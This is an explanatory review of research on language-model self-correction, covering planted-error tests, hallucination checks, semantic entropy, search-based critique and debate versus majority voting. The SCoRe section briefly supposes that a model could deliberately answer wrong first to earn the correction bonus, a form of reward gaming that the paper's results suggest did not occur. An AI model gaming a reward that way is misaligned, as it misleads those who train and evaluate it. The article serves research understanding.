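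Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none. Tsui attributes the blind spot in ordinary models to training on polished answers. In the ordinary training sets Tsui examined, at most about 10% of answers used a word such as "Wait" or "However" to change course. In two sets written by reasoning models, the median answer contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Reinforcement learning typically rewards a correct final answer even if the chain of thought went wrong, so a model can learn to flag a mistake it has made and correct it.

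The ability to correct errors seems to be present before such training, or at least easy to trigger. Qwen3-14B corrected 12% of the planted errors with its reasoning mode off, 84% with it on, and 88% with it off but "Wait" added. The evidence for the training-data explanation is still only correlational, because Tsui did not train otherwise identical models with and without examples of correction.

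The blind spot's size also depends on how the experimenter plants the error. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), ordinary models such as Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B recovered from altered reasoning steps on MATH problems about as often as QwQ, a reasoning model.

Planted errors are an imperfect substitute for hallucinations. A model asked for 1 + 1 would almost never answer 3, so a planted 3 conflicts with what the model would otherwise generate. When a model hallucinates a date, it usually does so because it gave that date a fairly high probability, so there may be no such conflict to notice.

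### Changing the label on an error

Chat software labels each part of a conversation by its source, such as the user, the model or a tool. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether these labels affect self-correction. They planted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, among a model's own thoughts and told the model to audit its reasoning. In other versions, they also repeated the claim verbatim as a user's message, a calculator's output or an entry in the system's memory. They tested 12 combinations of model and subject, most with 30 problems each.

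Llama-3.3-70B never explicitly rejected the false arithmetic when it appeared only among the model's own thoughts, but did so 87% of the time when it also appeared as a memory. For Qwen2.5-72B, the memory label raised the rejection rate from 17% to 70%. In ten of the 12 combinations, at least one of the outside labels produced a statistically significant increase.

Repeating the claim among Qwen's own thoughts raised the rate only to 23%, so repetition alone does not explain the effect. Setting the claim apart with brackets or a neutral tag raised the rate to between 33% and 40%, so part of the effect comes from separating the claim from the surrounding text. Warning Qwen that its earlier thoughts might contain errors lowered the rate to 3%.

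This test measures whether the model names the error and rejects it. Many final answers were right even when the model didn't do so, because it had silently redone the calculation. When the false claim appeared only in their own thoughts, Llama reached the right final answer on 70% of the problems and Qwen on 77%. With the memory label, Llama reached it on 57% and Qwen on 80%, and neither change was statistically significant. Relabelling makes an error easier for a reader to see, but it has not been shown to make answers more accurate. It also requires someone to already know which claim is false.

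An outside label doesn't reliably protect a model that has been told to trust the source. Qwen normally adopted a false claim from memory in 3% of cases, but the rate rose to 70% when Chen and colleagues added a sentence telling it to treat the memory as true without verifying it.

### Do stronger models make deeper errors?

As models improve, they make fewer easy mistakes, and the ones that remain may be harder to correct. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, calls this the error depth hypothesis. A model may fix a multiplication error when it recalculates, but if it has misread the problem, it is likely to misread it again. Li tested three models on 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems and had them review only their wrong answers.

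| | DeepSeek-Chat | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial accuracy | 94% | 66% | 70% |
| Number of wrong answers | 30 | 168 | 148 |
| Wrong answers the model recognised as wrong | 57% | 82% | 10% |
| Wrong answers corrected in one review | 17% | 27% | 29% |
| Wrong answers corrected within three rounds | 20% | 68% | 61% |

The evidence from a single review is weak. DeepSeek's 17% is five answers out of 30, and its 95% confidence interval, 6% to 35%, includes the other two models' rates. The gap after three rounds is much larger, but it doesn't show that depth is the cause. The evidence on types of error is also thin. Li had each model classify its own errors and reports that 44% of DeepSeek's came from misunderstanding the problem. That percentage must cover only some of the 30 errors, because no whole number out of 30 gives 44%.

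Results from Stav and colleagues are also inconclusive. On SAT puzzles, recovery rates calculated from their counts were highest for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the strongest of their five models, which corrected all of its few errors. On a set of free-form reasoning questions, its rate was the lowest, at 9%.

Li's table better separates noticing errors from repairing them. Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10% of its wrong answers as wrong but corrected 29% of them, so it must have repaired many simply by solving the problem again. GPT-3.5's 82% recognition rate is hard to interpret because Li did not measure how often it also called right answers wrong. For the same reason, the experiment shows how often models corrected wrong answers but not how often they spoiled right ones.

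Li also asked the models to locate their own errors, then gave them those locations as hints. The paper concludes that the hints hurt every model, but in its figures DeepSeek's correction rate rose from 17% to 27%. The other two models' rates fell by about half, perhaps because the hints pointed to the wrong step.

### When the question contains the check

Review brought the largest gains on SAT puzzles, where errors are much easier to notice and locate. Each puzzle is a list of conditions such as "x₁ is true or x₂ is false". One failed condition proves the answer is wrong and shows which variables could fix it.

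In experiments by Stav and colleagues, review removed an average of about 66% of errors on these puzzles. On other tasks, it changed up to 13.25% of all answers from right to wrong, compared with at most 2.1% on SAT. The 13.25% figure is for Claude Haiku 4.5 on multiple-choice reasoning questions. Only 35% of its first answers there were right, so review made 38% of its correct answers wrong (the harm rate).

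The SAT result may overstate the benefit of a separate review. The review prompt included an instruction to check the conditions one by one, while the first prompt included only a request for an answer that satisfied them all. Stav and colleagues point out that the review prompt added no new facts about the puzzle, but adding the same instruction to the first prompt might have achieved some of the gain.

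They also looked for a wider pattern across 23 kinds of question from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored how easy the answers to each kind are to verify. These scores had a correlation of 0.65 with the average gain from review, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation between the average gain and how much reasoning a task needs was 0.54.

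Review raised average accuracy by 13.4 points on puzzles about who is lying and by 12.7 on calculations with times. It lowered accuracy by 2.5 points on sports questions and by 4.3 on film recommendations.

There were exceptions. The largest gain, 16.2 points, came on logic-grid puzzles, whose answers the two models rated as fairly hard to verify. Completing bracket sequences scored highest for ease of verification but gained only 3.1 points. For Gemini 3 Pro Preview alone, the correlation was 0.13, perhaps because it had few errors left to correct.

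A model can't check an obscure date this way. A SAT puzzle states the conditions a right answer must meet, but the question "When did the swing bridge open in Tolsby?" contains nothing that distinguishes 1884 from 1887. The model can only rely on the same training that produced its first answer. If that training left it with a stronger association between the bridge and 1884, it will probably choose 1884 again when it reviews its answer.

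Recalling related facts sometimes helps a model catch a wrong date. For example, the year work began rules out 1884, but not 1886 or 1888. Many false dates contradict nothing else the model recalls, so ruling them out takes evidence from outside the model, such as a search result.

### Free-form and multiple-choice answers

The format of the answer affects what a review can change. With multiple-choice questions, the model can only switch between options, but in a free-form answer it can qualify a claim, withdraw it or invent a new one. Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, gave six small and medium-sized models the same questions in both formats and had them review their answers five times. One set of questions was about what the pronouns in a sentence referred to, and the other was about common misconceptions.

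One question was which church all Mexicans belong to. When it could answer in its own words, Llama-3.1-8B first answered the Roman Catholic Church. In its first review it withdrew the claim that all Mexicans were members, and by the third its answer was "None". In the multiple-choice version, it switched from one wrong option to another, that 95% of Mexicans are Catholics, and kept that answer until the fifth review.

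Rahmani and colleagues conclude that free-form answers improve quickly and then drift away from the question, while multiple-choice answers improve slowly because models seldom leave a wrong option. Their accuracy figures show much less movement than this suggests. These are the averages of the six models with the plain prompt:

| Average accuracy (%) | First answer | After one review | After five reviews |
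|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns, free-form | 21.3 | 22.2 | 21.7 |
| Pronouns, multiple-choice | 36.5 | 35.3 | 38.2 |
| Misconceptions, free-form | 73.3 | 71.6 | 72.6 |
| Misconceptions, multiple-choice | 57.5 | 59.5 | 61.9 |

After five reviews, only the multiple-choice answers about misconceptions had improved by more than two points. Stav and colleagues found the opposite pattern on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, where review significantly improved all five models on free-form questions but only two of them on multiple-choice ones. The two formats covered different tasks, so the difference may come from the tasks rather than the format. Multiple-choice answers are also not always stable, since GPT-3.5 lost accuracy on CommonSenseQA.

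Multiple-choice tests also usually have no "I don't know" option, so they cannot show whether a model would have abstained after reviewing its answer.

### Training a model to correct itself

Training can make a model much less likely to change right answers to wrong ones. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash attempt each MATH problem twice. Between attempts, they told the model that there might be an error in its solution, whether or not there was one. Before training, accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second.

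Training the model to imitate examples of successful correction barely helped. The examples contained mistakes the model had made before this training, and what it learned from them did not carry over well to the mistakes it made afterward. It also tended to leave its first answer almost unchanged. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced the same habit, because a model that gets the first answer right and repeats it gets as much reward as one that learns to correct itself.

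Their method, SCoRe, makes correction more rewarding:

1. The model attempts a problem twice, and a program compares both answers with the known one.
2. In the first stage of training, only the second attempt earns a reward. A penalty keeps the first attempts close to those of the original model, so the model has to learn to improve on them.
3. In the second stage, each right answer earns one point. The second attempt also earns a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁), where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive constant, ideally above 1.
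4. After training, the model reviews its answers without access to the known ones.

If α is 2, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns three points in total, more than the two points for two right answers. Two wrong answers earn none, and changing a right answer to a wrong one loses a point. A model could exploit this by getting its first answer wrong and then correcting it, but this model doesn't seem to have done so on MATH, because its first-attempt accuracy rose to 60.0%.

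Its second attempts reached 64.4%, a gain of 4.4 points. The paper's headline improvement of 15.6 points is the difference between this gain and the original model's loss of 11.2. Most of the change came from turning fewer right answers into wrong ones. The paper's figures imply that the harm rate fell from 30% to about 2%, while the recovery rate rose from about 10% to 14.5%.

Kumar and colleagues also trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on one set of programming problems and tested it on another, HumanEval. Its accuracy there rose from 52.4% on the first attempt to 64.6% on the second.

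They also compared correction with self-consistency, using the same number of samples. On MATH, voting among 32 independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while generating 16 answers, having the model revise each one and then voting raised it by 10.5. For a model trained this way, revising answers can therefore be a better use of computation than sampling more of them.

*S²R* (2025) first trained models to imitate examples of checking and correcting answers, then used reinforcement learning to reward them for doing it well. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on seven mathematics tests rose from 35.6% to 59.3% after training on the examples, and to 62.4% after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also made the model better at judging and correcting its answers. But the higher test scores may not come from correction alone, since the training could also have improved the model's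 first attempts.

SCoRe's results cover only mathematics and programming, where software can mark millions of answers automatically. They do not show that the method would help a model catch a false date or an invented reference. Rewarding factual accuracy requires some other way to mark answers during training.

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained a model by checking each answer against retrieved documents and giving an all-or-nothing reward for factual correctness. Hallucination rates in open-ended answers fell by 39.3%, and on short questions the model learned to answer "I don't know" when it lacked the knowledge. Its performance in mathematics, programming and following instructions did not suffer. The training made the model's first answer more reliable, partly by teaching it when to abstain, but did not teach it to review a finished answer.

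## Do independent checks and outside evidence catch invented facts?

Checking claims one at a time catches many invented facts, but it misses those the model repeats when asked again. Search catches more, and in a 2026 test it halved one leading model's rate of unsupported claims. Many of the unsupported claims that remained cited real sources that did not back them up.

### Checking a draft without seeing it

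Models often miss errors in their own text, so one remedy is to hide that text during the check. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had a model work in four steps:

1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that would test the facts in it.
3. It answers each question in a separate prompt that does not contain the draft.
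4. It reads the draft together with the new answers and writes a final version.

In an extended version, the model also judges whether each new answer agrees with the draft before it moves to the last step. The model never has access to a search engine.

Suppose someone asks a language model for a short biography of Edwin Marsh, an engineer made up for this example. The model writes: "Edwin Marsh was born in Hull in 1841. He designed Tolsby's swing bridge and its lighthouse, and he died in 1902." In fact, John Pell designed the lighthouse, and Marsh died in 1909.

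| Claim in the draft | Checking question | Answer without the draft | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Hull in 1841 | Where and when was Edwin Marsh born? | Hull, 1841 | Agrees |
| Designed the bridge | Who designed Tolsby's swing bridge? | Edwin Marsh | Agrees |
| Designed the lighthouse | Who designed Tolsby's lighthouse? | John Pell | Conflicts |
| Died in 1902 | When did Edwin Marsh die? | 1902 | Agrees |

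The final version leaves out the lighthouse but keeps the wrong year of death. The model could name the lighthouse's designer when asked about the lighthouse, but when writing a biography of Marsh, it could easily credit him with another structure in the same town. It had no better information about his death, so asking again produced the same error.

In one of the paper's examples, a model lists Hillary Clinton and Michael Bloomberg among politicians born in New York, but when asked separately where each was born, it correctly answers Chicago and Boston. In tests of similar questions with Meta's Llama 65B, only about 17% of the names the model listed were right, but it answered about 70% of the checking questions correctly. The method takes advantage of the fact that it is easier to recall where a named person was born than to think of people born in a given city.

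### What hiding the draft adds

Dhuliawala and colleagues compared several versions of the procedure on biographies. An automatic fact-checker with access to retrieved documents judged each claim. The last two columns below are products of the paper's averages, so they are approximate.

| Llama 65B biographies | Claims that were true | Claims per biography | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
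| Draft only | 55.9% | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Checked with the draft visible | 60.8% | 12.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Checked with the draft hidden | 63.7% | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Draft hidden, plus explicit comparison | 71.4% | 12.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 |

The full procedure raised the share of true claims by 15.5 points. Checking with the draft visible added 4.9 points, hiding the draft added another 2.9, and the explicit comparison added 7.7. Hiding the draft, the method's best-known feature, contributed the least here. The comparison also kept true claims that the simpler versions had dropped. With the comparison included, the number of false claims fell by half, and about half a true claim was lost per biography.

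Hiding the draft mattered more on lists. Dhuliawala and colleagues asked 56 questions about people of a given profession born in a given city. The share of listed names that were right rose from 17% to 29% when the model did its checking with the draft visible, and to 36% when it answered all the checking questions in one prompt without the draft. With the draft hidden, false names fell from 2.95 to 0.68 per question. Right names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38, a loss of more than a third that the paper describes as relatively small.

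On 418 questions that each had several short answers, the model found 46% of the correct answers, up from 38%, and 50% of the answers it gave were correct, up from 40%. Deleting errors could not have raised the first figure, so the model must have replaced some false answers with true ones.

Open checking questions also worked slightly better than yes-or-no questions on a harder set of lists. With the draft hidden, 22% of the names were correct with open questions and 19% with yes-or-no questions. A yes-or-no question such as "Did Edwin Marsh design the lighthouse?" repeats the draft's claim, and in some of the paper's examples ChatGPT tended to agree with such claims whether or not they were true.

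The model received no new evidence, so all of these gains come from the checking procedure. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that without outside data the method may confirm a wrong answer, as it did with Marsh's death. The biography results show the same limit. Llama with the full procedure outscored Perplexity AI, a search-based system, 71.4% to 61.6% overall, but Perplexity did better on very rare facts.

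### Disagreement among samples

Another approach is to repeat the original request and see whether the answers agree. A model will usually repeat a fact it has learned, while its guesses will vary, as DeepSeek-V3's guesses at a birthday did.

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) scores individual sentences by checking them against other generated passages. The software generates one passage at a temperature of zero and then 20 more at a temperature of one. For each sentence in the first passage, a model checks whether each of the other 20 supports it, and the score is the share that do not. If 17 of the 20 fail to support a sentence, its score is 0.85, and it is probably a hallucination.

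The test used 238 passages that GPT-3 had written about people with Wikipedia articles. Human annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The method's average score for each passage correlated at 0.78 with the human ratings, compared with 0.57 for a measure based on GPT-3's own token probabilities. The method takes a lot of computation, since checking a passage of eight sentences requires generating 20 extra passages and running 160 separate checks.

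Manakul and colleagues then replaced the 20 samples with the opening paragraph of the person's real Wikipedia article and kept the rest of the procedure the same, which separates the effect of outside evidence from that of the checking method. The correlation with human ratings rose from 0.78 to 0.86. The evidence helped most with entirely false sentences in passages that were not entirely false. The detection score for these rose from 53 to 65, on a scale where chance gives 30 and a perfect detector 100. For sentences with any error, the score barely changed, from 93.4 to 93.6, where chance gives 73.

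Samples can also differ in wording but not in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by sorting the answers into groups before measuring how much they vary. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other. The semantic entropy of a question x, in the notation of *SEReDeEP* (2025), a later detection method, is

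SE(x) = −Σ p(C | x) log p(C | x)

The sum is over the meaning groups C, and p(C | x) is the probability that an answer falls in group C. The simplest estimate of p(C | x) is the share of samples in that group.

Suppose a model answers the question about the Tolsby bridge ten times. Five answers mean 1884, whether they read "1884" or "The bridge opened in 1884". Four mean 1887 and one means 1891. With natural logarithms,

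SE = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.94

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing, and ln 10, or about 2.30, if all ten differed in meaning. A developer can set a threshold above which the system abstains or runs a search.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of model and task, using ten samples per question. It was higher for a randomly chosen wrong answer than for a randomly chosen right one about 79% of the time. Having the model judge whether its answer was true distinguished such pairs correctly 70% of the time, and an entropy measure that ignored meaning did so 69% of the time.

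The grouping sometimes goes wrong. When Llama 2 was asked about the launch of a television service, some of its answers were "1998" and others were "1 October 1998". The software put these in different groups, so it flagged a correct answer as a likely hallucination.

For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues combined sampling with a method similar to Chain-of-Verification. They split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. This method identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true.

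The main drawback of semantic entropy is the computation needed to sample several answers to each question. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) still describes the method as state of the art and proposes a way to estimate semantic entropy with less computation. A small classifier, called a probe, can also estimate it from the model's internal activations while the model generates a single answer. *SEReDeEP* estimates that using a probe reduces precision by about 10%.

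### False answers that never vary

If the model had answered 1884 all ten times, the semantic entropy would be zero and the false date would pass the check. Farquhar and colleagues say their method detects only arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next. It does not help when a model has learned a common misconception from its training data, or when its reasoning fails the same way each time.

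More samples do not solve this, just as they did not help self-consistency in the Tolsby case. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) points out that semantic entropy and one version of *SelfCheckGPT* depend only on the probabilities the model assigns to its outputs.

*SAC3* (2023) rephrases the question and asks a second model, to try to expose errors that the first model makes consistently. In its example, the first model says 3691 is not prime, and the second correctly says it is. A second model helps only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

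Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Models agreed more often when they came from the same developer or shared an architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, so choosing two accurate models does not make their errors independent. This may be partly because accurate models rule out the least plausible options and are left with the same plausible wrong one.

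*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. Correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. If the three models' errors are equally variable, averaging their forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only about 15%, compared with 67% if the errors were independent.

These figures probably overstate how often models share false beliefs. When an unlikely event happens, all sensible forecasters are wrong in the same direction, even if they reasoned differently. The paper cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but those come from earlier research on different questions. Forecasting also differs from recalling a fact. Still, given both papers, it is unsafe to treat agreement between two models as independent confirmation.

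### Searching before revising

A search result can contradict a false claim even if every available model makes the same claim. In *CRITIC*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) had a model answer a question from memory and then check the answer with Google. For each search, the model wrote its own query and received up to 400 characters from the top result. It then wrote a critique and a new answer, for up to three rounds.

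They also ran a version without search, in which the model had to generate the evidence itself. The table gives averages over three sets of factual questions, calculated from the paper's results. The scores are F1, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

| Average F1 | text-davinci-003 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| First answer, from memory | 59.7 | 62.1 |
| Critique without search | 59.7 | 64.4 |
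| Critique with search | 65.3 | 69.8 |
| Search while answering, no critique | 60.2 | 61.6 |

For ChatGPT, critique alone brought 2.3 points and search added another 5.4. For text-davinci-003, an earlier OpenAI model, the whole gain depended on search.

Kamoi and colleagues complain that some experiments allow a search engine only during revision. In the last row, the model instead searched while producing its first answer, using ReAct, a method that alternates reasoning with searching. With the same search engine, ChatGPT did slightly worse on average than it had from memory. On trivia questions its score fell from 79.2 to 69.8, perhaps because irrelevant search results displaced facts it could have recalled. Evidence was more useful when the model already had an answer to compare it with, so the gain from search in *CRITIC* depends partly on the critique. That may be less true of current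 systems, which can read much more than 400 characters of a page.

Outside feedback mattered less in arithmetic, where most of the information needed to find a mistake was already in the problem. ChatGPT solved 72.5% of GSM8K problems by writing short programs. Reviewing the programs without running them raised this to 77.0%, and reviewing them with their output raised it to 78.2%.

### Citations that do not support the claim

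Current models with search do very well on easy factual tests. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 and other models of its time, with browsing on, had hallucination rates between 0.6% and 5.7% on three tests of long factual answers. Rates are much higher when the questions are obscure and the model must cite a source for every claim.

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is such a test, built from 950 starting questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model asks two follow-up questions in each conversation. An automatic judge then looks up the cited sources, reads the full text where it can, and counts a claim as a hallucination if its reference is wrong or does not support it. For programming, the judge instead counts answers that contain at least one invented package, function or similar element.

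| Hallucination rate (%) | GPT-5.2 thinking | With search | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research questions | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
| Programming | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

Search lowered both averages, but with it GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on legal questions and Claude did slightly worse on programming. The experiment added no separate critique step, so these changes reflect access to search and how each model used it.

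Some of the improvement comes from search finding sources for claims the model would have got right anyway. A true claim with a bad citation counts as a hallucination here, and a model without search has to recall its citations from memory.

Fan and colleagues separated the two kinds of failure for research questions:

| Claims that failed (%) | Wrong reference | Source does not support the claim |
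|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 28.1 | 73.8 |
| GPT-5.2 thinking, with search | 6.4 | 51.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 83.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0 | 29.5 |

With search, wrong references became uncommon, and nearly all the remaining hallucinations were claims that the cited source did not support. In one example, a model stated that SimpleQA's questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA. The citation details are correct, but the paper requires questions whose answers do not change over time. Checking only that the paper exists would miss this error.

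One cause is that the models often could not open the PDFs their searches found, so they described papers they hadn't read in full. Claude more often cited encyclopedias, which were easier to read, while GPT-5.2 more often cited research papers. This difference probably explains part of why Claude's rate was lower.

Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer also reappeared later in the same conversation. Search does not remove the old answer from the conversation, so the model can still copy from it. Chain-of-Verification avoids this problem by hiding the draft.

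Fan and colleagues also tested models on short questions about obscure artworks and papers, some real and some invented. Models abstained more often when the item was invented. They were more likely to hallucinate about real but little-known items, as the example of the question in Māori suggests. Search could help with these questions, provided the system opens the source it finds.

Reading the source also seems to help the judge. It agreed with human annotators on whether the source supported the claim in 87.9% of about 120 cases. An older automatic checker that uses only search snippets agreed with them in 81.8%, a difference of about seven claims. The two annotators, who had read the papers, agreed with each other in 92.5%.

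## Does debate among models beat a simple vote?

Debate among copies of one model adds more answers from that model but, unlike a search engine, no outside evidence. The extra answers help, and debate usually beats a single answer. However, a plain vote among independent answers gives most of the same improvement and usually needs less computation.

### The original protocol

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, set out the form of debate that later experiments mostly copy. It normally uses three copies of one model and two rounds of discussion:

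1. Each copy answers the question separately.
2. Each copy receives the other copies' answers, including their reasoning, and writes an updated answer using them as advice.
3. The copies read one another's updated answers and revise again.
4. If they still disagree, the most common answer wins.

"Debate" is a generous name for this. No copy has to oppose another or look for mistakes.

On arithmetic with strings of random numbers, one copy of ChatGPT was right 67.0% of the time. A vote among three copies reached 69.0%, and debate reached 81.8%. Debate also raised the factual accuracy of biographies of computer scientists from 66.0% to 73.8%.

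The biographies are closer to hallucination, but the evidence from them is weaker. A language model scored each biography by checking it against a list of known facts about the person, so an invented claim about anything else did not lower the score. The debate was also not compared with a vote. A vote would have to be on individual claims, roughly as in *SelfCheckGPT*, because no two whole biographies are alike.

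### Giving the vote as many answers

The arithmetic comparison gave debate a large advantage because three copies that each answer once and revise twice produce nine answers, while the vote used three. Huang and colleagues therefore repeated the debate with the same prompts and compared it with votes among three, six and nine independent answers. They used all 1,319 test problems in GSM8K, while Du and colleagues had used 100.

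| Answers generated per problem | Vote, accuracy (%) | Debate, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.7 (single answer) | |
| 3 | 82.5 | |
| 6 | 85.3 | 83.2 (one round) |
| 9 | 88.2 | 83.0 (two rounds) |

When each method used nine answers, the vote beat the debate by 5.2 percentage points, or about 69 problems. After two rounds of discussion, the debate was only half a point more accurate than a three-answer vote, while adding six independent answers to that vote raised its accuracy by 5.7 points.

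Debate uses even more computation than the number of answers suggests, because in each round every copy also has to process a longer prompt containing what the others wrote.

This evidence comes from one old model on one kind of task. Arithmetic suits voting because correct solutions all end in the same number, while wrong answers tend to differ from each other.

### Voting against debate on seven benchmarks

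*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) made a broader comparison, testing nine forms of debate among five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. Each copy read all the other copies' answers, each read only some of them, or a central copy combined them. Each arrangement ran for two, three or five rounds.

The table shows the form of debate with the best average, in which each model read all the others' answers for two rounds. It used 15 answers per question, compared with five for the vote.

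| Accuracy (%) | One answer | Best debate | Vote of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4 | 76.0 | 99.0 |
| GSM8K | 87.1 | 88.7 | 94.0 |
| Professional medicine | 78.7 | 80.5 | 79.4 |
| Formal logic | 49.1 | 55.6 | 54.0 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 78.8 | 80.3 | 80.3 |
| CommonSenseQA | 81.5 | 85.7 | 83.0 |
| HH-RLHF (choosing the better of two texts) | 47.7 | 49.7 | 48.7 |
| Average | 72.1 | 73.8 | 76.9 |

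The vote scored higher than debate on average and used a third as many answers. But its lead depends entirely on the arithmetic test, which has only 100 questions. Without that test, the vote averages 73.2% and debate 73.4%. Debate tied the vote on one of the five multiple-choice tests and beat it on the other four, by at most eight questions each time.

Voting had a more solid lead with Llama-3.1-8B. It averaged 72.4%, compared with 69.9% for the best debate, and was still 2.3 points ahead when arithmetic was excluded. With GPT-4, voting and one round of debate scored within one point of each other on all four tests.

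When all five copies of Qwen read one another's answers, average accuracy fell with more rounds of discussion, from 73.8% after two rounds to 71.1% after three and 70.5% after five.

Choi and colleagues also found a fault that may have inflated some early results for debate. Software has to pick out the final answer from each reply, and the rule Du and colleagues used sometimes missed a correct answer because of its format. With that rule, Qwen scored 67.0% on GSM8K with voting and 75.3% with debate. When the prompt required a fixed format for the final answer, it scored 94.0% with voting and 88.7% with debate. The same fault could explain part of debate's original lead on arithmetic, but Choi and colleagues checked only GSM8K.

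### Why discussion may leave belief unchanged

Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for why debate adds so little. They represent a copy's belief as a set of weights, one for each possible answer. The probability that the copy gives an answer is that answer's weight divided by the total. Each time the copy reads another answer, it adds 1 to the matching weight.

Take a copy with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one. Its belief in the right answer is 3/5, or 0.6. It now reads one answer from a peer with the same belief:

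- With probability 0.6 the peer is right. The weights become 4 and 2, and the belief rises to 4/6, or about 0.667.
- With probability 0.4 the peer is wrong. The weights become 3 and 3, and the belief falls to 0.5.

The expected belief is 0.6 × 0.667 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6, exactly what it was before. The same holds for any weights and any number of peers. Let S be the total weight and p the belief in the right answer, so that the weight on the right answer is pS. If the copy reads n answers, each right with probability p, then

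expected new belief = (pS + np) / (S + n) = p

Mathematicians call such a process a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its current one. A particular debate can still end in near-certainty about a right or wrong answer. Under the theorem, movements towards the truth and away from it cancel out only on average over many debates.

Voting isn't neutral in this way. Suppose five voters answer independently and each is right with probability 0.6. The probability that at least three are right is

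10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

With 15 voters, the number of answers in a two-round debate among five copies, the probability that the majority is right is about 0.79. If each voter is right with probability 0.4 and there are only two possible answers, that probability is 0.32 with five voters and falls further as voters are added. With more than two possible answers, the right one can win even if it is unlikely to get a majority, as long as each voter is more likely to choose it than any other answer. Voting failed in the Tolsby example because the right answer was not the most likely one.

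A debate also ends in a vote, but the votes are no longer independent. If five copies with weights of 3 and 2 all read the same five first answers and then answer again, the second vote is right with probability 0.67, slightly below the first vote's 0.68. The same random set of first answers influences all five copies, so their second answers tend to be right or wrong together.

### How well the theorem fits the experiments

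The theorem predicts that the copies' average accuracy, before any vote, stays flat from round to round, and on several tests it did. On the medical questions, Qwen's average was 80.2% after both the first and the fifth round, and on HellaSwag it fell only from 79.0% to 78.7%. But on formal logic it fell from 49.4% to 40.5%.

Those figures start after the first exchange, so they leave out a much bigger change. On arithmetic, a Qwen copy answering alone was right 81.4% of the time, but after one round of reading the others' answers, the average fell to 54.0%. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 87.1% to 77.4%. The theorem therefore fits several of the multiple-choice tests, where debate and voting scored about the same, but not the two tests where voting clearly led, because discussion made the answers less accurate there.

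The theorem also makes two assumptions that may not hold in real debates. The first is that each copy's belief equals the average belief of the copies whose answers it reads, including itself. This is true for identical copies that all read one another, but not for every arrangement or for a mixed group of models. The second is that all the copies answer at the same time rather than in turn.

The most doubtful assumption in this model is that every answer counts equally. A copy gives an answer the same weight whether it comes with a careful proof or is a bare guess. It can't switch to a peer's answer because the peer carried a digit correctly and it did not.

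The theorem also covers a copy given only its own previous answer, so it predicts that repeated self-review leaves accuracy unchanged on average. Yang and colleagues found instead that accuracy moved towards a limit, which could be above or below where it started. This suggests that the theorem's model of belief is at best an approximation.

Choi and colleagues tested the effect of unequal influence among the copies by locking each copy's answer once it was right. This raised average accuracy after five rounds from about 71% to 83%, but it required oracle labels, the known correct answers that a real system lacks. When copies instead kept or adopted the majority's answer, debate reached about 76%, just below the plain vote.

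### When one good answer outweighs the count

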